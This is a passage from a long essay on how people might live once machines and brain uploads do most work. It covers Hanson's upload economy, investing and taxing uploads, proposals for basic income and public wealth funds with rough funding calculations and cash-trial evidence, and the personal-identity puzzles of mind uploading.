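Keeping the share fixed also takes a lot of saving. Suppose the household has $10,000 in capital and earns a return of about 64 per cent, while the economy grows by 59 per cent a year. Of the $6,400 it earns in the first year, it must reinvest about $5,900 to keep up, which leaves $500 to spend. The table compares this household with one that always spends twice as large a fraction of its capital.

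| | Household that keeps its share | Household that spends more |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in the first year | $500 | $1,000 |
| Spending after ten years | about $51,000 | about $74,000 |
| Share of the economy after ten years | unchanged | down 27% |

The bigger spender lives better for more than twenty years, although it owns a shrinking share of the economy. Hanson expects something similar for humans as a group. Their wealth would grow fast, but their share of all wealth would fall, because selection would favour uploads who reinvest and few retired humans would save as much of their income. He warned people who did not want to become much-copied uploads to get used to "leaving a rich but marginalized lineage". That lineage's standard of living would also depend on the price of land and energy, which uploads would want too.

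### Preparing before wages fall

For most people of working age, their most valuable asset is their ability to earn. A 35-year-old earning $50,000 a year can expect to earn $1.5 million by 65, and her savings may be a small fraction of that. Spreading those savings over many investments protects her very little if uploads take her job. Hanson therefore suggested that people also sell part of their future wages.

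Suppose a worker who earns $50,000 a year sells a fifth of her future pay for shares in an investment fund. The buyer collects $10,000 a year while her pay stays the same. If uploads push her wage to zero five years later, the buyer bears a fifth of the loss and she still has the shares. She has to find a buyer before investors expect this to happen, because after that they will pay very little. Financial firms would also have to offer such contracts widely, and tax rules that encourage people to put most of their money into a house would have to change. Hanson wrote that anyone who can't diversify should consider saving more.

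Hanson predicted that many people would do none of this and then demand that politicians fix their mistake. In Hanson and Hughes (2007), *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*, he said inequality among humans in his scenario would arise because some of them had failed to insure against it. That seems too harsh on people who never had much to insure with. James Hughes, a bioethicist who had attacked the 1994 essay in a book, urged him to consider the billions of people living on a few dollars a day. Some years later, Hanson told io9 that humans without assets "may or may not get charity from other humans".

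### Taxing uploads or banning them

Voters who object to competition from foreign workers would probably object much more strongly to competition from software. Hanson thought that if politicians had to respond, they should tax uploads and their copies and give the money to those who would otherwise lose, rather than forbid uploading. Total wealth would then grow more slowly than without the tax, but faster than without uploads.

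He doubted a ban would last, because some other country would go ahead or people would make copies in secret. He also thought delay would make the eventual change more unequal, because computers would keep getting cheaper during the ban. When it ended, the first few uploads could immediately run fast and copy themselves at little cost, and they might gain so much experience that latecomers never caught up. Billions of copies of a few dozen people could then fill almost every job.

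Hanson added in a footnote that, if each copy were counted separately, the tax would take from the poor and pay the relatively rich. Later, in the debate with Hughes, he suggested that an upload might earn $1 a year. At that wage, it would take a 10 per cent tax on 150,000 uploads to pay one human a pension of $15,000.

Hughes wanted to move money from rich to poor "regardless of their number or instantiation". Hanson asked him who the poor were. Each upload has a tiny income, but a family with a million copies may be rich. Humans have much larger incomes, but they need much more to stay alive. If governments limit copying to keep wages up, the worst off might be the uploads who never exist. Hughes did not think merely possible people have rights, but he agreed that the problem of copies was serious. He suggested a legislature might need two chambers, one representing personalities and the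 other bodies.

The footnote concerns only a tax on uploads themselves. A government could still fund redistribution by taxing the people who own the land and computers that uploads rent. Many of these owners would be rich humans.

Hughes also wanted labour laws for uploads, including one that reserved 30 per cent of their computing time for their own enrichment. Hanson doubted that such laws could raise pay very much. In his example, an upload called John Smith needs 10,000 workers. If hardware costs $1 a year per upload but the legal wage is $100, Smith can pay $1 million for a lawful workforce or secretly make 10,000 copies of himself, who will not complain, for $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers. To stop him, inspectors would have to check every computer capable of running an upload efficiently, and every country would have to take part. Both men accepted that this would require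 some form of global government. Hanson said he had analysed a lightly regulated world because it was the simplest place to start, not because he recommended it.

### How long it would last

*The Age of Em* assumes that the upload economy doubles about once a month. One reason is that factories today take roughly one to three months to produce machinery equal in quantity and value to their own. The other is that farming societies grew much faster than foraging ones, and industrial societies much faster again, so the next era might bring a similar jump. This pattern covers only three eras, and Hanson admits that it is weak evidence.

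With monthly doubling, the household with $500 a year would reach $15,000 in five months. Hanson expects the whole era to last only a year or two, although a typical upload, running a thousand times faster than a human, would experience that as one or two thousand years.

In 1994 he thought the upload era would end when somebody built human-level AI cheap enough to compete with uploads, or learned enough about the brain to redesign minds, perhaps by merging copies or splitting off parts of them. In the book, too, the upload era is followed by another, which may differ from it as much as it differs from the present. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, predicts that the humans' comfortable position will weaken even before then, as resources flow to companies that uploads control.

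This is a serious limitation for anyone asking whether people can live on their investments. Somebody who stops work at 40 may need an income for another 50 years, but the analysis covers only the first two. The returns in those two years could be large enough to support her for life, but only if her property survives the years that follow.

### Rich, but in charge?

Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, thinks that the scenario is wonderful for humans and that Hanson describes it badly. In a review for Econlib, he objected to the claim that humans would be "marginalized". If foragers and subsistence farmers owned 90 per cent of the industrial world's houses and financial assets, he argued, nobody would call them marginalized even though they did little of the work, because they would be fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge. In a shorter Econlib post, he called the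 prospect "very bright" for biological humans and blamed Hanson's lurid language for frightening readers.

In *Caplan on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that he had used the words of people who complained at his talks that humans would no longer be at the centre of events. He added that humans could own most of the upload economy "for a while". Caplan responded by asking whether we should feel bad for the majority shareholders of General Motors because they don't assemble cars themselves. The comparison works as long as humans keep their majority, but Hanson expects their share to shrink.

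Caplan expects humans to keep everything because he thinks uploads would be slaves. At first, humans would choose which brains to copy, and most people would not regard a copy as human, so the law would not protect it. Employers would then choose what Caplan calls the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint and whose uploads would never demand property or power.

Hanson agreed that employers would look for the most productive minds but did not think these would be docile. The most productive people he knew were nothing like robots. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between 1820 and 1850 but still had recognisable human personalities. He also saw little profit in slavery when free workers cost barely more than their upkeep. In *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, he pointed out that the first scans would destroy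 the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect good treatment as uploads or die against their will.

Caplan answered that research on motivation mostly concerns workers who can quit, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists did brilliant work in fear of execution. This is a fair criticism of Hanson's evidence, but one example does not show that terror works better than pay across a whole economy. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages of the book. According to *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Caplan judged 80 per cent of the claims on them wrong, while Hanson put the figure at 63 per cent by Caplan's own standards and traced half of the disagreements to docility.

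They also disagree about growth. Caplan says that zoning laws, natural resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks would slow it, and that he would be amazed if uploads even doubled the world's growth rate. Hanson replies that similar obstacles did not stop farming or industry from eventually taking off. If Caplan is right, small investors would gain much less. The world economy now doubles about every 15 years. If uploads cut that to seven and a half, the household with $500 a year would need about 37 years to reach $15,000. Wages might also fall more slowly, but that household could still be short of money for decades, even if humans on average did very well.

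### Whether the economy would still need owners

In *Book Review*, on his blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander agreed that humans would do well at first. He pictured them as a "doddering Neanderthal aristocracy" whose spending on one cheeseburger could keep thousands of uploads in luxury for a lifetime. He doubted that uploads would come before AI, and he thought Hanson was too calm about what competition would do to uploads if they did come first.

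Hanson expects employers to make small adjustments to upload minds, such as reducing sexual desire. Alexander pointed out that employers could go much further. They could give every worker the equivalent of a permanent stimulant, or take control of the parts of the brain that produce pleasure, so that an upload never wanted to think about anything except its task. He compared the result to an economy that keeps growing but benefits nobody, in which algorithm-run banks lend to algorithm-run companies that make goods for other such companies.

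Human investors also disappear from this imagined economy. Alexander thinks companies already gain efficiency by replacing human investors with automated trading, as they do by replacing human workers. A retired human supplies only capital, which uploads and companies may no longer need once they have saved enough of their own. She would still own her capital, but her income would depend entirely on her legal claim to it.

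Hanson's reply on Overcoming Bias, *Alexander on Age of Em*, dealt mainly with the uploads. He argued that breaks make people more productive, that a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and that love and friendship help people work together, so an employer who removed these things would get a worse worker. Alexander had a demanding job and wrote long essays in his spare time, and Hanson said an upload economy would want many copies of him more or less as he was. Hanson offered no assurance about the long term, and his evidence comes from ordinary brains, while Alexander was worried about what employers would do once they could alter brains.

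### Moravec's taxed robot companies

Moravec's plan to tax robot companies and pay everyone a pension did not require people to own anything. In *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he told Dike Blair that it would begin with public pension schemes, which were already running short of contributions from workers. Governments would make up the difference from general revenue, so taxes on companies would help pay for pensions.

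Moravec admitted that this was redistribution and accepted it "despite my free-market reflexes". High taxes normally risk discouraging work, but he saw no point in strong incentives to work harder if even people's best efforts could not compete with the machines.

Moravec thought poor countries could benefit too. Industry stayed away from them because their people lacked the right skills, which a fully automated factory would not need. A country could let robot companies in and tax them for the benefit of local people. Since some governments might be too weak to insist on this, he suggested international rules backed by bodies like the United Nations or the World Bank.

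His tax avoids the problem in Hanson's footnote because it falls on companies whose robots earn no wages, not on billions of poor uploads. It would also support the household that owns nothing. But it would give companies a reason to move wherever taxes were lowest. Hanson similarly told io9 that he expected the upload economy to flourish in the few places with the friendliest rules, and that those places would soon dominate the world.

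In a 1995 *Wired* article, excerpted in an archive at Elon University, Moravec said that writing and enforcing the laws for robots would be "the thing to do in the 21st century". *The Futurist* (1999) reported that he thought robots might so far surpass humans that people would live like animals in a nature preserve, or like pets.

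## Basic income and other public payments

People who own nothing can't live on investments, but they might live on public payments, as some pensioners with no wages and little capital already do. Moravec's proposed tax on robot companies would extend such pensions to people of all ages, and there are several other proposals for sharing what machines produce.

The best-known proposal is a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Robert Skidelsky argued in an essay for Project Syndicate that a UBI would let ordinary people live outside the labour market "in the same way the rich could always do".

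*Automation, Basic Income and Merit* (Nieswandt, 2020) reduces the popular argument for a UBI to the premises that automation will make most human work superfluous and that society should support superfluous workers. These premises justify helping people who lose their jobs, but not paying shareholders and people still in work. A guaranteed minimum income, which only tops up low incomes, would cost far less while most people had wages. As wages disappeared, almost everyone would qualify for the top-up, and the difference in cost would shrink.

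### Cash, shares and compute

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, first recommends measures to slow job losses, such as tax incentives for employers who keep their staff and insurance for people who have to take a lower-paid job. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, he thinks a large part of the workforce would probably need long-term income support. This could be investment accounts for everyone, or a UBI paid for by taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax.

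Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published alongside the essay, ties its recommendations to the American unemployment rate, which was then 4.3 per cent according to Huamani's *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (2026). At about 5 per cent, the company recommends training grants, wage insurance and wider access to existing capital accounts, which can currently hold only index funds. At 10 per cent, it would expand unemployment insurance. It reserves basic income and public shareholding for "unprecedented" unemployment, where it says it is less certain of the right answers. The unemployment rate leaves out people who have given up looking for work, so relying on it could start these measures late. Anthropic therefore suggests also watching wages, labour force participation and the labour share.

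Quartz's *AI is coming for our jobs* quotes Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, predicting a "universal high income (not merely basic income)", with the best medical care, food and homes for everyone. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, quotes him saying that work will be optional in less than 20 years and that nobody will need to save. These are predictions about how rich the economy will be, and they don't specify an amount or a tax. Musk has also called for the federal government to fund the payments. Bourne (2026), in *Debatable*, objects that this would be an unaffordable new entitlement to deal with mass unemployment that nobody has yet seen.

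In April 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that he "no longer believe[d] in UBI as much", according to City AM's *Sorry Elon, universal basic income won't solve the AI jobs apocalypse*. The following month, Knight reports, he told The Atlantic that fixed payments alone would not be enough and that people should own part of what AI produces. He suggested arranging this through a public wealth fund or "universal basic compute".

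A public wealth fund is a publicly owned pool of investments that can pay its returns to citizens. OpenAI proposed one in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a twelve-page policy document that describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". According to The Decoder, the document also recommends higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* criticizes the fund's mechanisms as vague.

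Senator Bernie Sanders proposes that the public take a 50 per cent stake in the large AI companies, which would give the fund about $7 trillion, according to *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026). Altman told Sanders that he wanted the public to own shares but couldn't support as much as half, according to people who knew of the conversation (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026, *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking*).

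Under universal basic compute, each person would get a share of the world's computing capacity. In a 2024 podcast, Altman suggested that people could use their share, resell it or give it away. Most people without wages would have to sell it to buy food, so in effect they would receive a cash payment that varied with the price of compute. If everyone got one computer of a fixed size, and computer prices halved every two years, as Hanson assumed, the rent from that computer would fall by 97 per cent in ten years. A fixed fraction of all compute would be much better to own, because its value would grow with total spending on compute.

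### What governments have said and done

Politicians have become more willing to discuss these ideas. Mureithi (2026) reports in *AI, the Future of Work* that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, once cautious about basic income, has acknowledged that it deserves serious consideration. His digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has suggested it could cushion the disruption from AI. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional* that a British minister, Jason Stockwood, has called for a UBI for the same reason. In June 2026 President Donald Trump said he would discuss "giving back something to the public" with AI companies, and predicted that the public would become very rich.

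Actual payments have been small, and none of the money in the following examples comes from AI. Taiwan gave every resident NT$6,000 in 2023 and NT$10,000 (a little over US$300) in 2025. A bill for another NT$10,000 passed its first reading in May 2026 and was in committee when Prochazka (2026), in *Taiwan is considering more universal cash. It should be permanent*, criticized Taiwan for repeatedly choosing one-off payments. *Universal Basic Income Transitions from Concept to Reality* (El Ciudadano, 2026) reports that the Marshall Islands, a Pacific country with about 40,000 people, has gone further and now pays unconditional transfers nationwide. They come to about $200 per person every three months. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982.

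### How much a tax could pay

A simple formula gives the size of a payment funded by a tax on capital income:

payment per person = tax rate × capital share × output per person

The capital share is the part of all income that goes to owners of capital. American output is about $90,000 per person, and the capital share is about 40 per cent. A tax of 33 per cent would then pay

0.33 × 0.40 × $90,000 ≈ $11,900 a year

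to every adult and child. If full automation sent all income to capital and output stayed the same, the payment would be

0.33 × 1.00 × $90,000 = $29,700 a year

A family of four would receive $118,800. When wages disappear, people need these payments, but the tax base that funds them also grows.

Both figures are too high, because part of capital income only replaces machines and buildings as they wear out. *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation* (Bond and Kremens, 2024) uses a capital stock worth 3.63 years of output that wears out at 4.32 per cent a year. Replacing it takes about 16 per cent of output, which leaves owners with 24 per cent of output instead of 40. A 33 per cent tax on what is left would pay about $7,200.

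American federal, state and local governments together spend more than a third of national output, and they raise much of the money from taxes on wages. Without wages, taxes on capital would have to pay for schools, hospitals and the army as well as the UBI. A UBI would replace part of today's pensions and benefits, but a tax of 33 per cent would still not cover everything unless output grew.

Growth would help a lot, because the payment rises in proportion to output. At the same tax rate and with all income going to capital, a "high" income of, say, $60,000 per person would require output of about $182,000 per person, roughly twice today's level. Output would take 36 years to reach that level at 2 per cent growth, and under two years at the 45 per cent growth in Hanson's model of an all-machine workforce. Musk's promise is therefore achievable if growth is fast enough and governments collect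 the tax.

In *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, Nayebi (2025) calculates how productive AI would have to be for its profits to fund a UBI without new taxes or new jobs. A summary, *An AI capability threshold for funding a UBI*, gives the threshold as about five to seven times the productivity of existing automation. The calculation covers only the size of the profits, and a government would still need a legal claim to them.

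A wealth fund starts with much less. Divided among 340 million Americans, $7 trillion comes to about $20,600 each, and at a 4 per cent return it would pay each person about $820 a year, which is too little to live on now. If the companies became 20 times as valuable and kept paying the same return, the dividend would be over $16,000 a year. The fund therefore works like insurance, since it pays most if AI companies come to take most of the income.

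A public stake in AI companies would also cost the public money if AI disappoints. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a public stake as protection against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. A government that pays its citizens from AI profits would have a reason to be lenient with AI companies.

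### Which payments would keep up

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares these proposals in one model. Output requires physical capital, including computers and robots, and instructions, which can come from people or AI software. People's ability to work is spread fairly evenly because everyone has one brain, but ownership of capital is concentrated, and ownership of AI even more so.

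As in Restrepo's model, labour's share of income falls towards zero once AI can do every essential task. The share going to AI software also falls towards zero, because copies of the software soon become plentiful and hardware becomes the bottleneck. Nearly all income then goes to the owners of computers, robots and other physical capital.

This makes the choice of tax important. The table gives their long-run results, which point the same way under partial and full automation.

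| Policy | Inequality of ownership | Inequality of income |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of capital for everyone | Lower | Lower |
| Tax on capital or compute, paid out as a UBI | Unchanged | Lower |
| Sale of permits to build computers and robots, paid out as a UBI | Unchanged | Lower |
| Tax on land or energy, paid out as a UBI | Unchanged | Somewhat lower |
| Tax on consumption, paid out as a UBI | Unchanged | Somewhat lower |
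| Tax on the use of AI software, paid out as a UBI | Unchanged | Unchanged |

A tax on AI software, such as a charge for each word a model produces, could raise money for a while but would eventually be taxing something that earns almost nothing. A tax on computers would keep raising money. Universal basic capital, which gives everyone shares, does best because it changes who owns the machines. The shares must not be transferable, though, or people short of money would sell them and the old inequality would return.

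Shares also grow with the economy automatically, whereas a cash payment grows only if the law provides for it. If a government fixed the UBI at $11,900 and output per person then grew by 5 per cent a year, the payment would fall from 13 per cent of output per person to 5 per cent over 20 years. Growiec and colleagues recommend linking a UBI to capital income, and expect the owners of capital to lobby against it.

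The model can rank policies but can't estimate the size of their effects, because it leaves out how people save and how markets set prices. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) does estimate them, and its results also support changing who owns capital. It measures inequality of wealth with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. Without any policy, the coefficient was about 0.63 in the simulation. Wealth taxes cut it to about 0.15, while income taxes and a UBI left it almost unchanged. Simulated governments that promised a UBI without taxing enough built up runaway debts.

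Bond and Kremens compare taxation with slowing automation. In their model, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, so automation approaches completion but never reaches it. Tasks depend on one another, and a shortage of people for the unautomated ones pushes up wages. Households are either workers, who invest badly, or capitalists, who invest well. Workers keep a stable share of income if automation is slow, but capital's share rises towards 100 per cent if it is fast enough.

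A government that wants workers to consume at least a fraction *X* of national income can tax capital and pay them, or it can hold automation back until their wages make up that fraction. The long-run growth rates are

with payments: *g* = η(*A*(1 − *X*) − δ − ρ)

with slower automation: *g* = η(*A*(1 − *X*)^(1/(1 − σ)) − δ − ρ)

where *A* is the output per dollar of capital in a fully automated economy, δ is the rate at which capital wears out, ρ is people's impatience, σ measures how easily one task can replace another, and η does the same for consumption and leisure. Using their estimates for the present American economy (*A* = 11.1 per cent, δ = 4.32 per cent, ρ = 2 per cent, and 0.5 for both σ and η), a guarantee of 20 per cent of national income gives growth of about 1.3 per cent a year with payments and 0.4 per cent with slower automation. With neither policy the economy would grow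 by 2.4 per cent, but workers' share would dwindle to nothing.

Payments work better than holding automation back because a tax takes a share of what each machine produces, while holding automation back makes every machine less productive. This result doesn't depend on the numbers chosen, as long as tasks can replace one another at least a little. But the comparison includes only consumption and leisure, so it leaves out any value people find in having a job. It also assumes that the government can collect the tax.

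They also estimated that automation was too slow for capital to take over. With the values above, that would happen only if machines took on more than 2.4 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, and the actual rate was about 0.9 per cent. The data end in 2019, before the current generation of AI, so they provide little reassurance about the next few years.

*Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* models workers who vote on taxes in their own interest. In the long run they tax capital more heavily than labour and pay themselves a partial basic income. In a simulation of the American economy, however, they do better by lowering capital taxes and payments during the transition. The gain is worth only 0.7 per cent of their consumption, so it is a weak argument for delay, particularly if the tax would be harder to introduce later.

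### Mobile capital and dear land

A UBI funded by capital depends on the capital staying where the government can tax it. If half the taxable capital in the earlier example moved abroad, the payment would fall from $11,900 to less than $6,000. Software companies can move their profits abroad more easily than carmakers can move their production lines.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) proves that a proportional tax on profits does not change how much a firm automates. For example, a firm might make a profit of $10 million by replacing 100 workers or $8 million by replacing 50. After a 33 per cent tax it would keep $6.7 million or $5.4 million, so replacing 100 would still be more profitable. This is a defect given the paper's aim of discouraging excessive automation, but an advantage for someone who wants machines to fund a UBI. The proof does not cover a firm's decision to move to another country.

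Countries could agree on a tax, but this is difficult because each can gain by undercutting the others. Growiec and colleagues describe some alternatives. A government could tax a company on its sales in the country, wherever its computers are. It could sell companies permits before they build data centres, which makes evasion harder. Or it could tax land, which nobody can move. However, Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that natural resources account for less than 5 per cent of income, so even a 100 per cent tax on that income would raise at most $4,500 per American at today's output.

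That share could rise if machines compete with people for land and energy, as Barnett expects, but the cost of living would then rise too. Suppose a person spends $12,000 a year on food and housing and $12,000 on everything else. If machines make everything else free but competition for land triples the cost of food and housing, the person needs $36,000 a year, and a payment of $29,700 no longer buys what $24,000 used to. A tax on land could give back some of the increase, because it would raise more money as land became more expensive.

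Critics such as City AM make a similar point about the present, arguing that people would spend extra cash on things AI can't make more abundant and so drive up their prices. *Universal Basic Income Could Worsen Inflation and Reduce Employment* (Joshua Bandoch and Kevin Corinth, 2026) warns of inflation and trillions of dollars in new federal spending. A UBI paid from taxes does not have to raise prices overall, since it moves spending power from some people to others. But poor households spend a larger share of their income on rent than rich ones, so rents could rise where few new homes get built.

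### Countries without AI companies

The formula gives much lower payments in poor countries. The table uses rough figures for output per person and the same 33 per cent tax.

| | Output per person | Payment if capital earns 40% of income | Payment if capital earns everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $90,000 | $11,900 | $29,700 |
| World average | $14,000 | $1,850 | $4,600 |
| Kenya | $2,200 | $290 | $730 |

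Even the lower payment would matter to many Kenyans, but the calculation assumes that Kenya can tax the owners of the capital. If Kenyan businesses replace their staff with AI rented from American companies, Kenyan workers lose their wages and the profits go to the United States. *Universal Basic Income Is Coming. AI Forced the Conversation* (Mureithi, 2026) lists Kenya, India, Nigeria and the Philippines as countries where AI threatens many outsourcing and customer service jobs.

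Growiec and colleagues point out that foreign ownership can make a country look more equal. If all the profits go abroad, no one at home gets rich from them, and the country as a whole is poorer. Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues (2021) modelled automation in 17 world regions and found that it strongly affected the gaps in output per person between regions but only moderately affected each region's total output.

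A single global tax, shared equally among everyone, could pay each person the world average in the table, $4,600 a year. That would be a large income for most people in the poorest countries, but less than a sixth of what Americans could get by keeping the tax on American output for themselves. The American proposals described here are for payments to Americans. Anthropic says the principles of its framework are meant to be global and hopes to discuss them with other governments, but it has not proposed a fund for other countries. Moravec's suggestion that poor countries tax robot factories within their borders would help only if the companies needed to operate there.

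### What cash trials have found

OpenResearch, a non-profit group that Altman helped to fund, ran one of the largest American trials from 2020 to 2023. It enrolled 3,000 people with low incomes, aged 21 to 40, in Texas and Illinois. A lottery chose 1,000 of them to receive $1,000 a month for three years, and the other 2,000 received $50 a month for comparison. The larger payment, $12,000 a year, happens to be almost exactly what the tax in the first example would pay.

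*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that the recipients worked one to two hours less a week than the comparison group and spent most of the extra time on leisure. They were also a few percentage points less likely to be in the labour market. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that the recipients felt less stressed and had more reliable access to food in the first year, but that these gains had faded by the second.

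A German trial paid 122 people €1,200 a month from 2021 to 2024 and compared them with 1,580 who received nothing. The participants were aged 21 to 40, lived alone and had moderate incomes. *Basic Income and Labor Supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) reports no significant reduction in work, with both groups working about 40 hours a week. Recipients were more satisfied with their lives and had better mental health. But with only 122 recipients, the trial could easily have missed a fall in work as small as the American one.

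In Finland, 2,000 unemployed people received €560 a month in 2017 and 2018 and could keep it if they found work. The payment was about the same as their previous benefit, so the trial mainly tested the effect of removing conditions. Kela, the Finnish benefits agency, found that recipients worked about six more days over a year than other unemployed people. In a survey, recipients rated their satisfaction with life at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.8 in the comparison group. Most of those invited did not answer the survey, and more contented people may have been more likely to respond.

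These trials are good evidence against the fear that people would stop working if they got a modest payment. They are much weaker evidence about life after full automation, since everyone in them could still look for a job. A permanent payment might reduce work more than a temporary one, because a 30-year-old who knows that the money will stop in three years would be unwise to leave her career. But that would hardly matter once employers no longer needed people. It would matter more whether people could live well for decades on the payment alone, which no trial has tested.

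Small trials also can't show what happens when everyone gets the money. *Universal basic income in a financial equilibrium* (2026) notes that trials are kept small because they are expensive, so they directly benefit only a few people with low incomes. A national UBI would affect rents and taxes, but a trial with a thousand recipients spread over two states has no noticeable effect on rents and doesn't raise anyone's taxes.

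### Purpose without work

One worry is that people in a society living on payments would be comfortable but miserable, because work gives people a routine, company and a sense of being useful as well as an income. Amodei writes that the need for meaning and purpose is "ultimately more important" than the need for income, and that policy can't directly meet it.

Unemployment makes people miserable. In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile mill had closed. The villagers had far more free time, yet they borrowed about half as many books from the village library as before. *Marienthal* (1933) describes people who lost track of their days and gave up activities that cost nothing. But they were also very poor, so it is hard to tell how much of this came from losing work rather than income.

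*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that separated the effects of work from those of income. Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh, 745 in all, were assigned to paid work, cash of equal value or neither. Work improved their psychological wellbeing substantially more than cash did, and 66 per cent of those employed were willing to keep working for a time without pay. This is strong evidence that a payment does not replace everything a job provides, at least for people in a refugee camp, who have little else to do.

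Retired people don't work either, and many are content. The difference may be that nobody expects them to have a job. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014), in *Changing Identity*, found that unemployed Germans became substantially more satisfied with their lives when they retired. Clark (2003), in *Unemployment as a Social Norm*, found that unemployed people in Britain were less unhappy when more people around them were also out of work. If nobody had a job, there might be no shame in being without one.

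This reply is plausible, but it accounts for only part of what people lose. Work did the refugees good even though most of their neighbours had no job. Retirement can also do harm even when it carries no stigma. In *Mental Retirement*, Rohwedder and Willis (2010) compared the United States, England and 11 other European countries and concluded that early retirement worsened the memory of people in their early sixties. Someone who is 20 when wages vanish would also have no career to look back on, as retired people do, and would have to find another source of pride.

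People can do difficult and useful things without an employer who profits from their work, as amateur musicians and volunteer lifeboat crews do. The refugees' willingness to work without pay suggests that governments or charities could organise such activities for people who wanted them. This would be much easier if participants had a secure income.

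## Becoming an upload

People who live on investments or public payments would depend on an economy run by minds faster than their own. Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil looked forward to people joining the machines instead. Moravec's robot surgeon uploads a person in a single operation, while Kurzweil expects a merger over many years. In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2011) describes how people would add electronic implants to their brains, find that chips do each job better than neurons, and keep converting until the electronics did most of their thinking. According to The New Atlantis, Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that people would voluntarily "merge with technology" and that hardly any ordinary humans would be left by 2100.

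### The case for uploading

The most obvious gain is a longer life. Hanson pointed out that an upload could save backups of its brain state. If an accident destroyed its body, a technician could install the latest backup in a new one, and the upload would lose only its experiences since the last save. Hanson thought uploads might still go mad or lose the ability to learn after a few hundred or thousand years of experience.

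An upload could also live cheaply and think very fast. Nerve signals travel at about 100 metres a second and electronic signals at up to 300 million. Kurzweil expected electronic brains to think thousands to millions of times faster than biological ones.

Speed would affect who could take part in events. At a thousand times human speed, an upload lives through eleven months while a biological colleague sleeps for eight hours. The colleague could own shares in the upload's company but could hardly help run it. The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, writes that people who want to match the speed and capacity of machines will probably have to give up their biological brains entirely.

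These benefits are large, but a person who consents to uploading will enjoy them only if he survives the process.

### Whether the upload would be the same person

Chalmers describes three ways to upload a mind. In destructive uploading, technicians take the brain apart to scan it. In nondestructive uploading, a scanner records the same detail while the brain keeps working, although Chalmers saw no technology on the horizon that could do this. In gradual uploading, a tiny robot attaches itself to a neuron, learns to imitate it and takes its place, and this is repeated until no neurons remain.

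Nondestructive uploading gives the best reason to think that an upload is only a copy. Suppose a clinic scans Dave and leaves him unharmed. He goes home, and the upload wakes up in a computer with the same memories. Both believe they are Dave, but his wife and his bank will probably treat the one with his body as Dave. If the upload is not Dave in this case, it is hard to see why it would be Dave if the clinic had destroyed his brain during the scan. The upload would be exactly the same, and it seems strange that destroying Dave's brain could turn someone else into him.

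People's reactions to uploading may depend on whether they imagine two copies of the same mind. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, a study of public approval of uploading, used a story in which the original body dies, so that participants would not imagine this.

One answer to the objection is that a person survives as whichever later being has the closest connection to him. As long as the man with Dave's body is alive, he is Dave, but if the scan kills him, the upload is Dave. Whether the upload is Dave then depends on what happened to something else, which is an uncomfortable result. Chalmers thinks an optimist does better to treat the case as a division. If surgeons could put the two halves of a brain into two bodies, each of the resulting people would have an equal claim to be the original. They can't both be identical to him, because they are not identical to each other,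 but he might in some sense survive as both. If Dave survived as two people in this way, both would have a claim to his house and bank account.

Chalmers argues that gradual uploading suggests the opposite conclusion. Suppose doctors replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do exactly what the old tissue did, and finish after 100 months.

1. After each month's replacement, the patient is the same person as he was the month before.
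2. If that is true of every month, the patient at the end is the same person as Dave.
3. So the patient at the end, who has no biological brain left, is Dave.

The second premise follows from the logic of identity: if A is B and B is C, then A is C. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to reject the first premise and say that in some month the doctors killed the patient by replacing 1 per cent of his brain, although neither he nor anyone else noticed. Smaller steps make this harder to believe. If the doctors replaced one neuron at a time, the loss of a single neuron would have to be fatal, but people lose neurons all the time.

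A critic can reply that similar reasoning would prove that one grain of sand is a heap, since taking one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap. Perhaps Dave survives each step to a large degree but hardly survives the whole process. Chalmers answers that the body replaces the matter in everyone's brain over the years, so if gradual replacement kills people, it may be killing all of us already. The comparison isn't exact, because the body replaces tissue with more tissue, not circuits. Whether the difference matters depends partly on whether circuits can support consciousness.

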